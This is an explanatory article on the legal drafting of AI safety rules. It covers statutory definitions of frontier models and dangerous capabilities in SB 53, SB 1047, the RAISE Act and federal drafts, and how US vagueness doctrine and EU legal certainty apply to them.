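# Technical expertise and legal drafting in AI safety standards and statutory definitions of dangerous capability

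## Who writes AI rules and what legal force the text has

Rules for advanced AI appear in statutes, agency regulations, technical standards, codes of practice, and the safety policies of the companies that build the models. People who know the technology but have no legal training, such as researchers, standards committee members and company policy staff, often draft the original wording. Courts, regulators and auditors then have to apply that wording to particular companies and models.

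A "dangerous capability" is an ability of an AI model that could enable or cause severe harm. For part of 2025 it was a defined term in SB 53, a California bill on the largest AI developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, lists four such abilities, the first being "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A court applying a term like this must decide whether the model has the ability, and the legal consequences depend on that decision. Schuett notes in passing that courts ultimately have to answer yes or no, in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a legal paper that discusses the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

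Evaluators, the people who test models, rarely get an answer of that kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a closely related question, whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" and chose to treat the model as if it could. On a virology test the model scored 0.58, compared with 0.59 and 0.55 for two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Those two had ranked in the opposite order on an older implementation of the same test, and Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero.

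The error margins that evaluators report with such scores may also be too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the usual estimates substantially understate uncertainty because they leave out disagreement between judges and sensitivity to prompt wording. The wording of a rule determines who turns this graded evidence into a yes-or-no decision and what test they use. The consequences of that decision depend on the legal force of the text.

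### Five kinds of text, from statute to company policy

A statute has the greatest legal force of the five. Elected legislators enact it, and legislative counsel, the legislature's professional drafters, usually put it into legal form. Much of the substance comes from outside the legislature. Three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored SB 53, which in California means that they promoted the bill and worked on it with its author. Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), a bill-tracking page, lists ten published versions between January and September of that year, so the final wording has no single author.

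In Washington, too, Semafor reported in 2026 that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on a Senate safety bill that the public had not seen. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the draft was meant to draw comment before the bill was introduced. Anthropic published its own framework for a federal law, which would require independent testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computation (Quartz, 2026).

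An agency regulation ranks below the statute that authorises it. Subject specialists and agency lawyers normally write it together, and the agency commonly enforces it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the same institute, gives two reasons for leaving detail to agencies: they can build deeper technical knowledge than congressional offices, and amend a rule more easily than Congress can amend an act. However, a company can challenge a regulation in court on grounds that would fail against a statute.

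In the paper's example, the US Department of Energy in 2010 defined "small electric motor", a term in a federal energy statute, as a motor of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Unless Congress had delegated the definition to the agency, a court would now choose the reading more faithful to the statute. The department's knowledge of motors would count only as far as it persuaded the judge. The same would apply to an agency that has to define "frontier model", a common name for the most advanced AI models.

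Technical standards are documents of requirements written by a standards body, and companies may ignore them unless a law gives them force. European law gives force to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. The standards for the EU's AI Act are written by JTC 21, a committee that two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society, and most have technical or compliance experience. They apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings, but the Commission says they do not draft the text. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities enforce the Act rather than the standard itself, but a company that follows a cited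 standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that an authority that believes the company has broken the law must prove it.

Codes of practice have even less legal force. The European Commission convened independent experts, including computer scientists and lawyers, to draft the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, and then endorsed the result. Signing is voluntary and helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate compliance in another way.

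The lowest-level text is the safety framework, a developer's own document on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Researchers and policy staff inside the company write it, and until recently nobody outside the company could enforce it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. The committee's July summary of the same duty does not include the words "comply with". A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

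A statute can therefore move a text from the bottom of this ranking of legal force nearly to the top. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework to meet both the Californian statute and the EU code. Documents that began as internal policy may not be ready for legal enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which one developer lists capabilities that worry it and admits that the exact threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present". That is candid and sensible in a research plan, but an attorney general could not prove a breach of it because it sets no definite requirement.

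### What a statutory definition does

The definitions at the front of a statute do much to determine its scope, though readers without legal training tend to pass over them as preliminaries. Schuett divides the scope of a law into what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. The terms that set each of these usually get their meaning from a definition elsewhere in the text.

SB 53 assigns legal duties through its definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid making materially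 false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk, broadly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, arising in one of several listed ways. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

The penalty clause in the California Legislature's text applies only to large frontier developers, a category that depends on revenue. A company with revenue of $499 million that concealed a critical incident would break the law but would not face the Act's civil penalty. Changing the revenue threshold therefore changes which companies are subject to the penalty, even if the penalty clause stays the same. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million during 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis lists this among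 the changes made to address opponents' concerns. In the same round, legislators merged the separate definition of "dangerous capability" into that of "catastrophic risk".

A definition with unclear scope does harm even before any case comes to court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the effects. Some companies comply with rules that do not apply to them, others accidentally fail to comply and suffer the consequences, and everyone spends more on litigation over scope. The public also gets weaker protection and pays more for enforcement.

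### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett drew six requirements for a good legal definition from EU and US law and used them to argue that legislators should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define a law's scope. He does not consider the list exhaustive or equally suited to every country, but he knew of no earlier list that traced each requirement to a legal origin.

| Requirement | What it demands | AI example | Legal origin |
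|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | The definition leaves out cases the rule was not meant for | "Systems that achieve goals" takes in a program that plays games | Proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | It catches the cases the rule was meant for | The same wording misses a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians | Effectiveness |
| Precise | It is clear whether a given case falls inside | "Rational agent" leaves open how often the system must choose the best action | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine |
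| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can, in principle, apply it | "Able to manipulate its physical environment" needs no technical training | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine |
| Practicable | A decision takes little effort and uses information normally to hand | A court cannot run a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, for every case | Good legislative practice |
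| Flexible | It survives technical progress | A definition tied to reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, fails if developers abandon the method | Good legislative practice |

The last column matters when two requirements conflict. Courts can strike down a measure that is too unclear under the EU principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable, or under the vagueness doctrine, its rough counterpart in US constitutional law. No comparable doctrine requires flexibility, so a law that gives up some flexibility ages badly but stays valid.

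Precision and flexibility often conflict. Schuett observes that a broader description of a technical method will last longer but be less exact. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, combined a broad definition with a precise threshold. The definition covered models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. That wording could fit a model of any design in any year, but competent readers could disagree about whether it fit a particular one. The order also set an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations for general-purpose models. Developers can count these operations and estimate the total before training starts. However, the number of operations has no fixed relation to danger, and as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation.

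Definitions by capability do not resolve the conflict between flexibility and precision for the capabilities most important to safety laws. Schuett rated such definitions flexible, because they seem able to accommodate technical progress, and precise, because many capabilities are binary, such as whether a system can physically manipulate its environment. That is true of a robot arm, but not of "significantly help" or "expert-level assistance", where the evidence comes in degrees and experts disagree, as they did over Mythos 5.1.

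Some lawyers would reply that imprecise language is normal in statutes and that courts give it meaning case by case. Schuett argues that leaving the definition to courts does not remove the problem, because judges would have to develop one that met the same six requirements and companies would have to wait for the cases. He accepts that vagueness is a matter of degree and that common-law lawyers are more comfortable with judge-made definitions than civil-law lawyers are.

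### Why experts draft first and why lawyers want the pen

The argument for having technical experts draft AI rules is that they can judge whether a test measures the danger a law is meant to address. One test in the Anthropic system card asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. It covers ten pathogens, with five criteria for each, so an official could use it as a legal trigger by counting the passes. But Anthropic's evaluators recognize that the automatic scoring can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would produce no functioning virus, and the company plans to drop the test. If a statute had adopted it, officials would now be enforcing a poor proxy for dangerous capability.

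Technical drafters also know which evidence matters. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's decision on a higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, found that the decision rested mostly on exercises with human participants and comparatively little on automated scores. A statute that required a benchmark score would have missed most of the evidence the company relied on.

Lawyers start by considering who will later want to challenge the text. Suppose an authority seeks a penalty and the case depends on the meaning of "expert-level assistance". The company's counsel will ask what level of expertise the term requires. Anthropic's scoring guide distinguishes a junior specialist with one or two years' experience, a knowledgeable specialist and a world-leading expert, but the statute does not specify which level applies. Counsel will then call the chemist who scored the model at zero. A scientist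 may regard that score as one of a spread of ratings, but the defence can use it as evidence against the penalty.

Reading a text this way also leads to exceptions. The July version of SB 53 counted more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" as catastrophic. A fall in a company's share price after an incident could exceed that amount even if nobody was hurt and nothing was destroyed. The final text excludes loss of equity value. It also protects statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and excludes risks from information that is already public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presents these changes as responses to the bill's opponents, so they show how hostile readers find weak points in a text but do not prove what lawyers achieve when they draft alone.

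Such repairs can create new technical questions. The exclusion for public information applies only where the same material is available elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". A model might gather scattered published steps into one working protocol and correct the errors in them. A biologist would have to judge whether the result is substantially similar to its sources, and the lawyer drafting the exclusion needs that judgment before settling on the wording.

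## Legal certainty and vagueness: the tests courts apply

When a law's wording is unclear, a court can strike the law down, or it can leave the law in place and refuse the penalty an authority wants to impose under it. The US vagueness doctrine, which courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the EU principle of legal certainty both tolerate a good deal of imprecision, and neither treats every badly worded rule as vague.

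### Four faults in wording

A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began to require a licence from shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". An appeals court objected that "designed" might refer to the manufacturer's intention or the retailer's. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it referred to the manufacturer's, since an ordinary business person would read the word that way.

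A term can have only one meaning and still be vague, because it has no clear boundary. Cincinnati once made it an offence for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. Everyone knows what the word means, but nobody can predict what will annoy a stranger. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1971. The Court described annoyance as a completely subjective standard in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a leading statement of the vagueness doctrine.

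A general term covers a great deal, but its boundary is clear. California's AB 2013, a law on disclosing AI training data, has no threshold for company size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A two-person start-up may find the law burdensome, but it can't doubt that the law applies to companies its size. In *Hoffman Estates*, the justices gave the example of a seller of corncob pipes. If a state court read the village's ordinance as covering every pipe, the seller could not call the law vague. He could only object that the definition is over-inclusive because the village never meant it to cover his goods.

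Over-breadth has a narrower meaning in US constitutional law. A law is overbroad if it prohibits speech or other conduct that the constitution protects, even if its wording is precise. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued that Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, meaning AI that adds realistic intimate body parts to an image, was overbroad. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page in the AI Challenge Watch litigation tracker, the court refused to block the ban mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had shown no irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

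These faults need different repairs. The drafter has to choose one meaning for an ambiguous term and supply a criterion for a vague one. A general rule may need an exemption or no change. Adding definitions will not fix an overbroad ban, because they only clarify its unconstitutional reach.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

In April 1969 about 200 people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the school's treatment of Black students. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned, who received a $25 fine under an ordinance against wilfully making a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. He argued that the ordinance was void for vagueness.

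The U.S. Supreme Court tested for vagueness by asking whether a law gives a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, and whether it gives police, judges and juries explicit standards rather than leaving them to settle basic policy case by case. A law that fails to give notice can trap innocent people, and one without explicit standards invites discriminatory enforcement. The justices were also concerned that people who cannot tell what a law prohibits will avoid saying things they are entitled to say.

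The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Rockford's ordinance, though it called the question close. The phrase "tends to disturb" might have troubled the justices on its own, but the Illinois Supreme Court had already read similar words in a Chicago ordinance as requiring an imminent threat of violence. The justices inferred that the Illinois court would limit Rockford's ordinance to actual or imminent disruption.

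The rest of the text narrowed the phrase further. The noise had to be incompatible with normal school activity, the city had to show that the noise caused the disruption, and the person had to act wilfully. At Grayned's trial, the city's witnesses described hundreds of pupils crowding the classroom windows and unusual lateness after each change of period, while defence witnesses denied that anything of the kind had happened. A jury can decide between accounts like these. A drafter who needs an open-ended word in an AI law can likewise tie it to an effect that witnesses or records could establish.

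### The looser test for businesses

Flipside, a shop selling records, jewellery and smoking accessories, challenged the Hoffman Estates ordinance before the village had enforced it. The U.S. Supreme Court said that judges in such a case should first ask whether the law is overbroad, meaning that it reaches a substantial amount of constitutionally protected conduct. If it is not, they should examine the challenger's own conduct, because a business that the law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is vague as applied to others. To invalidate the ordinance on its face, Flipside had to show that it was vague in all its applications.

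The Court has since qualified that last requirement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal sentencing case, it said that a provision can be unconstitutionally vague even if some conduct clearly falls under it. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) that a challenger must normally first show that the law is vague as applied to its own conduct.

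The clarity the Constitution requires depends on the kind of law. *Hoffman Estates* relaxes the test for economic regulation, because businesses can be expected to read the rules before they act and can often ask the authority what a rule means. The test is also more lenient for laws with civil penalties, since the consequences are less severe than those of a criminal conviction. Requiring intent can also make a law less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because someone who means to do what the law prohibits has less reason to claim a lack of notice. The test is stricter when a law threatens free speech or another constitutional right.

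Rice describes these categories as blunt in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, and AI disclosure laws are hard to classify under them. California's SB 53 regulates companies and carries civil penalties, which favours the looser test. But many of its provisions require developers to publish information, so a developer can argue that the law compels speech and that the stricter test should apply.

Flipside lost, although the Court judged the ordinance by the relatively strict standard for quasi-criminal laws. The village's guidelines listed "roach clips" without explaining the technical term, but the justices held that its meaning was clear enough in the drug paraphernalia trade. Flipside admitted to selling the clips. The phrase "marketed for use" was clearer still, because a retailer cannot market goods for a purpose without intending it. Flipside had displayed *Marijuana Grower's Guide* close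 to its pipes.

A law can survive this test even if it is poorly drafted. The village attorney who wrote the ordinance, the village president and the police chief all testified, and their testimony showed confusion over whether it covered certain items. The Court took the risk of discriminatory enforcement seriously but would not strike the ordinance down before anyone had enforced it. It also noted that the village could still adopt regulations to narrow the unclear parts.

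### What an agency meant but did not write

An authority can also lose a case under a rule that everyone accepts as valid. In the 1970s a federal construction standard required a railing around every "open-sided floor or platform" at least 6 feet above the level below. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to safety citations, quotes the standard in one of its decisions. Inspectors cited roofing companies whose employees worked on flat roofs without railings. A worker can fall as easily from a roof as from a floor, and the commission at first accepted that the standard covered both.

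In *Diamond Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1976), the Fifth Circuit held that a safety standard for floors remained valid but could not support a penalty for an open-sided roof. If the drafters had wanted to cover such roofs, the court said, they "could have and should have said so", as they had for roof openings and roof holes. Its reasoning was close to the vagueness doctrine in requiring that a safety standard with monetary penalties give employers fair warning and limit the discretion of the officials who enforce it. The court repeated that passage in *R. L. Sanders Roofing* (1980) and again found that a roofing employer had not had enough notice.

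By June 1976 OSHRC had dropped its own wider reading of the standard. In *Frank Briscoe Co Inc*, employees had laid roofing pans within four feet of the edge of a building. The commission saw no reason why the employer could not have put up a guardrail, but accepted that the standard did not apply.

Later courts took the principle further. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rule on toxic waste was permissible, but cancelled the $25,000 fine because the company could not have worked out that reading from the text.

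People who write technical rules are prone to this problem because they read their own text with a particular hazard in mind. Suppose a committee requires developers to test every model "before release". Its members may think a company's internal use of an untested model is the greater danger. But a developer that never offers the model to customers can argue that it has not released anything, and *Diamond Roofing* supports that defence.

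### Legal certainty in the European Union

The EU principle of legal certainty also requires notice, so that people can know their rights and duties and act accordingly. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applies the principle more strictly where a rule has financial consequences, as it held in *Ireland v Commission* (1987). In *Könecke* (1984) it required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for any penalty, even a non-criminal one. This requirement matters for the AI Act because the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

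Criminal penalties also fall under the principle of legality, which requires the law to define offences and punishments clearly. A law meets this requirement if people can tell from its wording, with the help of the courts' interpretation where necessary, which acts will make them liable.

In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company has to consult a lawyer to understand it, particularly when the company is carrying on its own trade. The court relied on *Cantoni v. France* (1996), from the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of unlawfully selling medicines because he sold products such as vitamin C. The statutory definition of a medicine was broad, but France's highest court had already taken a clear position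 on such products, and a lawyer could have warned him.

*Intertanko*, case C-308/06, is the clearest example of a court upholding an open-ended term. A 2005 directive required member states to penalise ships' discharges of polluting substances if the people responsible acted intentionally, recklessly or with "serious negligence". Tanker owners and other shipping organisations argued that crews could not know when they would be liable because the directive did not define "serious negligence".

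The Court of Justice rejected the claim in 2008. It reasoned that negligence is a test of liability for situations that no legislator could list in advance, and that all the member states' legal systems already used the concept to mean an unintentional breach of a duty of care that the person should and could have met. "Serious" negligence could only mean a patent breach of that duty. The Court also reasoned that a directive takes effect through national laws, which would define each offence.

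The last reason would not help defend the AI Act. As a regulation, the Act applies directly, so a company cannot look to national law to fill in the definition of its duties.

In *Grayned* and *Intertanko*, the courts relied partly on earlier legal usage. Illinois cases helped establish the meaning of "tends to disturb", and "serious negligence" was already a concept in the law of every member state. A phrase coined for an AI bill, such as one describing what a dangerous model can do, has no such history. Judges can define it when a case first raises it, as the Court of Justice did for "serious negligence", but they have less earlier law to draw on, and the first defendant can argue that nobody could have predicted their definition.

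Trade usage can also give a term a settled meaning. "Roach clip" survived a vagueness challenge because the trade understood it. A new technical term can survive for the same reason if developers already use it consistently and the authority can prove that they do. Drafters can instead borrow an established legal term, but it may settle less than it seems to. Negligence, for example, depends on what a careful person would have done. If developers disagree about how a careful company tests a model, the word will survive a challenge but still leave them unsure what the law requires.

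### X.AI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 gave a US court an early chance to apply the vagueness test to terms from AI development. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of each system. The statute lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material, and the collection period. xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect.

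xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law was vague in several places. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", so a dataset might be one collection downloaded from one website or the whole public internet. It also does not specify how much detail developers must give. A developer asked whether its data include intellectual property might answer yes or no, or might have to say more. xAI said it had no way of knowing whether a summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages".

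The twelve topics are also only a minimum, because the summary must cover matters "including, but not limited to" them. Finally, xAI objected that one provision concerns data used to train a system, while another concerns data used in its development, which the company says is a much larger set. This complaint is about ambiguity, since each reading has a reasonably clear boundary but the developer cannot tell which one applies.

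On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against the company while the case went on. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

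The judge conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but he read it together with the list that follows, which he called precise. He was not persuaded by the objection that the list was incomplete. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a criterion can be clear enough without any list of factors, so a criterion with a partial list was likely to be clear enough too.

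In answering xAI's objection to "dataset", the judge pointed to the company's own complaint, which used the word without difficulty throughout and did not allege that the industry found it ambiguous. This is close to the reasoning on "roach clips", and it suggests that a stronger challenge would need evidence that competent developers, given the same training data, would count the datasets differently.

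The order leaves several questions open. The judge said that determining the meaning of "training" and "development" data would require evidence of legislative intent and industry usage. xAI had also asked whether it must report on systems that it licensed from others or built on, but he declined to answer because the company had not claimed to have any. The motion had challenged the law both on its face and as applied to xAI, but the order treats it only as an as-applied challenge, which limited it to problems that xAI actually faced. The judge added that later evidence might change the result. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, likewise notes that the court had not endorsed the law's constitutionality.

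The order also does not say how long a summary has to be. Popular AI reports that OpenAI and xAI have posted disclosures describing their data in broad groups, such as public internet data and data from users. These disclosures weaken the claim that developers cannot tell what to write, but they do not establish that the state would accept so little, and a developer that publishes two paragraphs still runs some risk.

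xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case, No. 26-1591, on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Meanwhile the duty to publish remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the proceedings before him.

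The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction. xAI argues mainly that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and vagueness is a secondary argument. Judge Bernal saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that the company would eventually win on the speech claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling on speech could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling on vagueness would probably do less damage beyond AB 2013, because it would depend on that law's wording.

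### Valid provisions that nobody can enforce

A provision can pass every test described so far and still be useless to a regulator. The vagueness doctrine and legal certainty protect the people a rule binds. They do not ensure that a regulator can win a case, which requires someone who owed the duty, a breach the regulator can prove, and a penalty.

A rule that "frontier models shall be tested for biological risks before release" would probably survive a vagueness challenge if the statute defined its terms. But one company may train a model, a second may modify it and a third may sell access to it, and the rule does not specify which of them must run the test, so each can claim that the duty falls on the others. AB 2013 is better drafted in this respect because it places its duty on developers and, as Popular AI notes, defines them to include anyone who substantially modifies a system.

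Fixing vagueness can make a violation harder to prove. A requirement of intent helps a law survive a vagueness challenge, as it did in *Hoffman Estates*, but the authority then has to prove what the defendant intended. In that case, the village could point to the drug-related books displayed beside the pipes. Evidence that an AI developer knew its published summary was false would lie mostly in internal messages and training records, so the regulator needs a power to obtain them. Under AB 2013, the state can easily prove that a developer posted no summary, but it would need the company's own files to prove that a posted summary left out a dataset.

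Some provisions name the right company and set a condition that is easy to prove, but attach no consequence. Technical standards that use "should" often have this weakness, and so do parts of SB 53, whose civil penalty does not apply to developers below the revenue threshold. AB 2013 contains no penalty. An Assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely route for enforcement, according to Popular AI, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to enforce AB 2013. The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, but it does not specify whether a missing summary counts as one violation or many.

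## Defining a dangerous capability in a statute

A legislature that wants to control dangerous AI models can define a capability, a risk or a harm, and its choice determines what an authority must later prove. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding the mistake in a novice's failed attempt to grow a virus, and evaluators can test for it before release. A risk is the chance that a capability will lead to damage of a certain size, so it also depends on who can use the model, how many of them would try to misuse it and what safeguards they would meet. A harm is damage that has already happened, which investigators can measure but regulators can no longer prevent.

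The risk a model poses depends on who can use it as well as on what it can do. A model with a dangerous capability may pose almost no risk on an isolated computer, and less than a weaker model that anyone can download.

### From capability to catastrophic risk

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies, proposed that governments regulate general-purpose models that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The phrase does not specify how dangerous is sufficient, and American drafters have since tried several ways of defining that threshold.

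| Text | What it defines | Wording on help with weapons | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Capability | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Unstated |
| SB 1047, March 2024 version | Capability | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" otherwise | Having no large model at all |
| SB 1047, final version | Harm | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model | Public sources, through an exclusion |
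| SB 53 (2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act | Risk | "expert-level assistance" | A human expert, and public sources through an exclusion |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Risk | "assistance that is not publicly available" | Public sources |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Risk | The same, with cyber weapons added | Public sources |

The executive order compared what non-experts could do with a model to what they could do without it, but did not specify what they would have instead, such as a textbook, an internet connection or last year's model. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses, such as training the model to refuse. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the wording as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold, because the tasks a model could perform had to pose a serious risk to security,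 the economy or public health. The paper adds that risk is even harder to measure than capability.

The March version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a clearer baseline. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, reports that the bill defined "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable mass casualties from a weapon, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or a model's own criminal conduct, or comparably severe harm. The harm also had to be much harder to cause without "a covered model", meaning any large model the bill covered. A developer therefore could not defend itself by arguing that a competitor's large model gave the same help.

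That version included abilities that would emerge only after outside experts modified the model. Before training began, the developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude any such ability, and certify that determination under penalty of perjury. If it could not exclude one, it had to work under safeguards. To certify that it could, the developer had to swear to the limits of a model that did not yet exist, including what the model could do after outsiders modified it.

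The final bill used "critical harm" instead. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, summarises this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage that a model caused or materially enabled in one of several ways. The *Guide to SB 1047* quotes an exclusion for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. The harm was fairly easy to recognise, and the difficult judgement was now whether the risk was "unreasonable".

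SB 53 put the risk itself into the definition. Between July 2025 and enactment, legislators widened the definition by lowering the casualty figure from more than 100 people to more than 50, but several other changes narrowed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the July list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted text covers a cyberattack only if the model engages in it with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang uses a model to write software that shuts down hospitals, and 60 patients die, the cyberattack clause does not apply because the gang directed the attack. The clause on expert-level assistance does not apply either, because it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

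New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Legislators then replaced the article containing that term. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word from California's SB 53. A company can use one legal analysis for both states, but both laws now have the same gap for human-directed cyberattacks.

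The federal texts changed quickly. In June 2026 the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, replaced "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". It left out the requirements of material contribution and a single incident, and kept only the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. Seven weeks later Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) restored both requirements and the missing exclusions. It also added cyber weapons to the list without defining "cyber weapon". This addition would cover the hospital attack if a court accepted that the gang's software was a cyber weapon.

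### Proving a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the Secretary and the developer could disagree about whether "imminent" adds any requirement.

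The risk must be "foreseeable and material". To show that it was foreseeable, the Secretary would look for the developer's test results, warnings from its staff and published research on similar models. The developer holds most of this evidence. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed assessor with access to their unredacted records. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

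Evidence alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because the bill sets no probability threshold. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected death toll as a one-in-ten chance of 100, and a judge could call either, both or neither material. The bill requires an official to write criteria for a "material" change to a safety framework but does not expressly authorize criteria for a material risk, so the courts would have to decide what counts as one.

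The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Before any attack, the best evidence is a trial that compares people using the model with people working without it. Developers can run such trials, and a verification organisation or government laboratory could repeat them. After an attack, investigators would want the attacker's exchanges with the model. The developer may have kept them, but it would have no record if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

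The June draft covered harm "as a result of" a model's conduct, which might have been harder to prove even though the wording looks looser. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a drug-sentencing case, the Supreme Court read "results from" to cover only harm that would not have happened otherwise. A model that supplied one useful step among many could contribute materially without meeting that test.

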